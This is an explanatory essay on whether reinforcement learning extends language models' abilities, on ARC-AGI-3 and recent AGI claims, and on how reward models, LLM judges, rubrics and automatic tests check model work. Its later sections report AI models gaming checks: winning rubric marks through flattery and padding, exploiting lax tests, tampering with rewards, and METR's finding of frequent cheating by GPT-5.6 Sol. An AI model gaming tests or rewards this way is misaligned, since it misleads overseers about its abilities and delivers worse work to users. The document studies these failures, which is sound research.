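The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. Reinforcement learning had therefore made some solutions harder to reach, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

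*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The answers before training used the most probable token at each step, but when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29. In a separate experiment, short training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored presentation, so longer training added some reasoning ability.

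### Replies to the ceiling

The best-known reply is ProRL, or prolonged reinforcement learning, from researchers at Nvidia (2025), who argued that most experiments stop too early. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, with controls to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. They reported that it could solve some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The largest gains came where the base model had been weakest, which is hard to explain if training only improves consistency.

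Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found another way past the ceiling. They tested each model 256 times on every training problem to find those it almost never solved. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and reinforcement learning followed. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The gain probably depended on the teacher's solutions, though there were few of them.

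Reinforcement learning has more opportunity to extend a model's abilities when the model acts as an agent. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must search for the film and then use the result in a second search. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 200 search questions and gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions like this. It solved 81, compared with 77 for the base model and 73 for a copy trained on expert demonstrations. On mathematics without tools, which was not in the training, it solved 84 both before and after.

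The lead of 81 to 77 comes from five questions gained and one lost. If training made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with training on demonstrations is firmer, because the two trained models disagreed on ten questions and the one trained with reinforcement learning was right on nine of them.

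*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect for another search agent, which scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the base model would catch up, since in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the base model overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

Consistency may also matter more than the dispute suggests, because a model that only becomes more reliable can gain what is effectively a new ability on long tasks. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time finished 37% of its attempts. A base model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish about one in 38,000, so it would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate from 90% to 99% would make the task feasible without teaching the model any new kind of step.

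This still doesn't let a model solve a problem that needs an idea it never has. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more consistent where it already succeeds, and may bring out new behaviour near the limit of what it can do.

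### ARC-AGI-3

All these experiments used small or medium-sized models. The largest commercial models have had far more practice, and ARC-AGI-3 is the most direct test of whether they can handle something unfamiliar. It comes from ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's series of reasoning tests. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them.

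When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the provider adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

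Memory accounts for much of the difference. In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores in the standard harness, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

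Either harness is defensible. The adapter is arguably closer to how people play, since they don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, where every company's model faces the same conditions.

Astra also learned the games quickly. In the adapter, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed the same level. ARC Prize calculated these medians from tests of about 500 members of the public. This result is close to intelligence as Chollet defines it, but his definition also takes into account the knowledge and practice a system starts with, which nobody has measured for Astra.

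That omission matters for transfer because some of the games are public, so a developer could train on them and generate thousands more in the same style. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that four leading laboratories reported scores on the ARC-AGI tests in 2025, which gives them a reason to train this way. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did so, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model in general terms to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

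Outsiders can't tell whether Astra was trained on similar games, because developers rarely disclose their training tasks. If it was, its score resembles the large gains Xi and colleagues found within a single environment. If not, it has shown more transfer than any of the controlled experiments. The scores from March are easier to interpret. By then the leading models had trained on huge collections of tasks, but almost none of that skill had transferred to these games, at least in the standard harness.

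ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change" in capability, but not AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules with no element of chance, and have definite goals, while much human work has none of these properties.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Others have claimed that AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there". The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account did not use the term. Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived".

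TechSpot notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year and that his company sells AI chips. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester accepts a modest version of the claim and accuses sceptics of raising the standard for AGI toward superintelligence.

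In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it listed only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed abilities. The comparison also includes ten very different tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

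Besides Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath, OpenAI reports 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests don't share a scale, so these scores don't prove that Astra is worse at automation than at mathematics. They are consistent with the view that ability is highest where developers have the most training tasks whose results can be checked.

The AGI Society also warns about combining evidence from different systems. A company can have one model that is excellent at research and another that is excellent at office work without having a single model that is good at both. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

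Some of the best-known sceptics had set out their objections before Astra appeared. LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether, so a higher score on a general test is unlikely to persuade him. Sutskever objected in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models generalise far worse than people. He compared models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. The judges of a competition can't distinguish the two students unless they know how much each practised.

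## Whether success can be checked outside mathematics and code

Practice on tasks with verifiers carries over only partly to other work, so a developer who wants a model to be good at nursing or diplomacy will probably have to train it on something close to nursing or diplomacy. This training requires a score for each attempt. A program can test code, but no program can tell whether a letter to a grieving family is good. The main substitutes for such tests are models of human preference, language models acting as judges, written rubrics, and real outcomes.

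### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check, and calls this the verifier's law. A task suits training best if it has five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
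3. The check can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the solution's quality.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, measures them and builds on the best. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks that how easily a task can be checked is the best predictor of whether neural networks will learn to do it. Karpathy adds, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts.

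Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence because it leaves few failures to compare with the successes. The same problem affects a survey by Yu and colleagues, who found that studies of self-play in language models cluster in fields with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming. They take this as a sign of the verifier's law, but researchers also prefer fields where they can measure progress, so the survey doesn't show that training would fail elsewhere.

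An easy check is not enough either. A computer can instantly check whether two 300-digit primes multiply to a given number, but nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from their product. A model that practised on this problem would score zero every time. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score. This helps a developer compare two models, but it gives a model no feedback on a problem it has never solved.

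### Models of human preference

A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual formula for the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

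*Where and What to Reward?* reports that chat training improved performance in mathematics and code, which is some of the best recent evidence that training with a reward model works. But a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and Yu and colleagues warn that it often picks up style, such as length, instead of the quality of the content. People also make mistakes when they compare answers, and Wen and colleagues (2024) showed that training on their preferences can lower a model's true performance.

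These errors become more serious as training continues. Suppose longer answers in the comparisons were usually better because they contained more facts, and the reward model learned to give 1 point for each correct fact and 0.5 points for each sentence of padding. Readers also value each fact at 1 point, but each sentence of padding lowers an answer's value to them by 0.2 points. The model being trained knows only ten relevant facts.

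| Stage of training | Facts | Padding sentences | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Early | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Middle | 10 | 6 | 13 | 8.8 |
| Late | 10 | 30 | 25 | 4 |

At first, the model raises its score mainly by adding facts. Once it runs out of facts, it can raise the score only by adding padding, and the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the effect for learned reward models in 2022, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts. True quality rose and then fell, while training kept raising the learned score.

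Later researchers tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Some combined several reward models, so that an answer had to score well on all of them, and others separated the effect of length from the rest of the score. These methods require developers to train and run extra models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) mentions limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point, which prevents some real improvement as well as false improvement.

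### Judges and rubrics

A developer can instead ask an existing language model to judge, for example by scoring each answer out of ten. This needs no new human comparisons, but the judge has its own biases. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. If each judge had to pick the better of two answers, guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 37% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36%, so these features tended to mislead both. With a rubric, their accuracy rose to 64% and 75%. The best judge, GPT-OSS-120B, improved from 50% to 84%.

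Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for things the answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. Suppose a medical answer identifies a dangerous drug interaction (weight 5) but doesn't tell the patient to see a doctor (weight 3). Recommending an unnecessary scan has weight −2, and the answer doesn't do this. Its reward is $(5+0+2)/10=0.7$.

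Training on rubrics can work well. In experiments by Kwan and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-7B on human-chosen prompts with rubrics from stronger models raised its score on a test of writing research reports from 33.2 to 52.1. (SCOPE's self-written rubrics did about as well.) On WildBench, a set of ordinary user requests, the same training raised the score only from 33.8 to 35.4. Rubrics seem to help most when a good answer has to include particular facts, because these are easy to list in advance.

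The quality of the judge makes a large difference. Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of one model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then had three leading models check the judges' marks. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that each judge newly accepted as met. In medicine, all three checkers rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's new acceptances early in training and 65% later. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

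The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models also win undeserved marks through flattery, self-praise and wordiness.

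Yang and colleagues found that training with rubrics also leads to over-optimisation. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much marked the model's answers to different questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge could be biased too, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it couldn't explain the fall.

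Yang and colleagues blame criteria that stay the same throughout training. A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy list can satisfy the criterion "well-organized" each time, whatever the list contains. Their remedy, rubric dropout, randomly removes 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all attempts at a question. With 50% removed, the stronger judge's average over the last 200 steps rose from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and stopping the original training at its peak would have given a better result.

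A developer who doesn't want to pay for a stronger judge needs another way to tell when real improvement has ended and training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues measure how closely the model's ordinary behaviour matches its behaviour when it is given the rubric. In their four runs, this measure correlated closely with the checkers' scores (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them.

A stronger judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and needlessly long. A rubric can give credit for six facts without penalising the four false claims around them, and its author has to foresee each such fault.

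### Real outcomes

The remaining substitute, which Silver and Sutton propose, is to reward a model based on real outcomes, for example giving it 1 if a customer keeps the product and 0 if they return it. Cursor's model for suggesting code edits already learns this way and receives its reward within seconds. Few other outcomes are known so quickly, and many, such as election results, come from events that nobody can repeat.

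Even an outcome that arrives quickly can be a noisy reward. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four software maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with automatic tests. Maintainers decide which changes go into a software project. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some fixes were badly written, and others failed to solve the problem or broke something else. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that they couldn't do better.

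The maintainers also reviewed fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. If a model wrote eight equally good fixes, each with an independent 68% chance of approval, all eight would be approved only about 5% of the time. In almost every other group, GRPO would reward some fixes and penalise others even though they were equally good. These errors would average out over enough attempts, but maintainers can't review millions of fixes.

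### When the tests are wrong

Automatic tests are faster and more consistent than maintainers, but they can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

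OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them reliably, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%. But even if every other problem is sound, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision put the figure at 27.4%, and engineers put it at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. For 9.4% of the tasks, the flaw engineers picked most often was a test that would pass an incomplete solution.

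These are benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from the same kind of records, so the same flaws can get into training. A test that is too strict teaches the model to avoid correct solutions, and one that is too lax can teach it to cheat. Suppose one of eight attempts solves the task properly, three exploit a gap in the test, and four fail. The four that pass get the same reward, so training strengthens the exploit three times as often as the honest method. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out when updates favour exploits in this way. It also cites research in which models that had learned to exploit one reward went on to tamper with rewards more directly, an unwanted form of transfer.

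Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the task's rules to get a better result. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

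| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | Over 270 | – |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. The wording of its instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated. If a developer had trained on the same tasks without noticing the cheating, the training would have rewarded every attempt that METR caught.

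### Whether checking is easier than doing

Optimists reply that a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the model it checks. Wei's examples support this for some tasks but not for others:

| Compared with doing the task, checking is | Examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | Sudoku; building a large website; finding an obscure fact online |
| About as hard | Adding two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs |
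| Harder | Fact-checking an essay; finding out whether a new diet is healthy |

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Anybody with an answer key can mark a competition problem, and a computer with good tests can check a program in seconds. Doctors do similar preparation when they write rubrics for medical questions. But somebody has to know what a good answer contains before the model attempts the task, and that becomes harder as models take on work that experts can't do themselves.

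Judges are also getting better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' marks on individual criteria with the majority view of their three leading models:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
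| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

The three leading models agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. OpenAI similarly reports that better models helped it find faulty tests in benchmarks that would once have been too expensive to look for.

However, the figures in this table come from answers written before training. Training pushes the model toward answers that the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. A judge that is wrong about 5% of ordinary answers may be wrong about a much larger share of the answers produced during training. GPT-OSS-120B remained reasonably reliable as a judge during training, but the model it was judging had only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find more of the judge's mistakes.

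The optimistic reply is therefore strongest where a computer can check an answer against facts or rules set out beforehand, as in formal proofs, web searches with known answers, and travel plans with strict limits. It has moderate support for expert questions in medicine and science, if the judge is strong, the rubric penalises errors as well as rewarding facts, and training stops in time. Much less evidence supports it for creative writing, where training with human-chosen prompts and rubrics made two of Kwan and colleagues' three models worse.

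Even a better judge can only partly assess work whose value depends on later events. It might detect that a new diet lacks an important vitamin, but it can't determine from the plan whether people who follow it for twenty years will be healthier.
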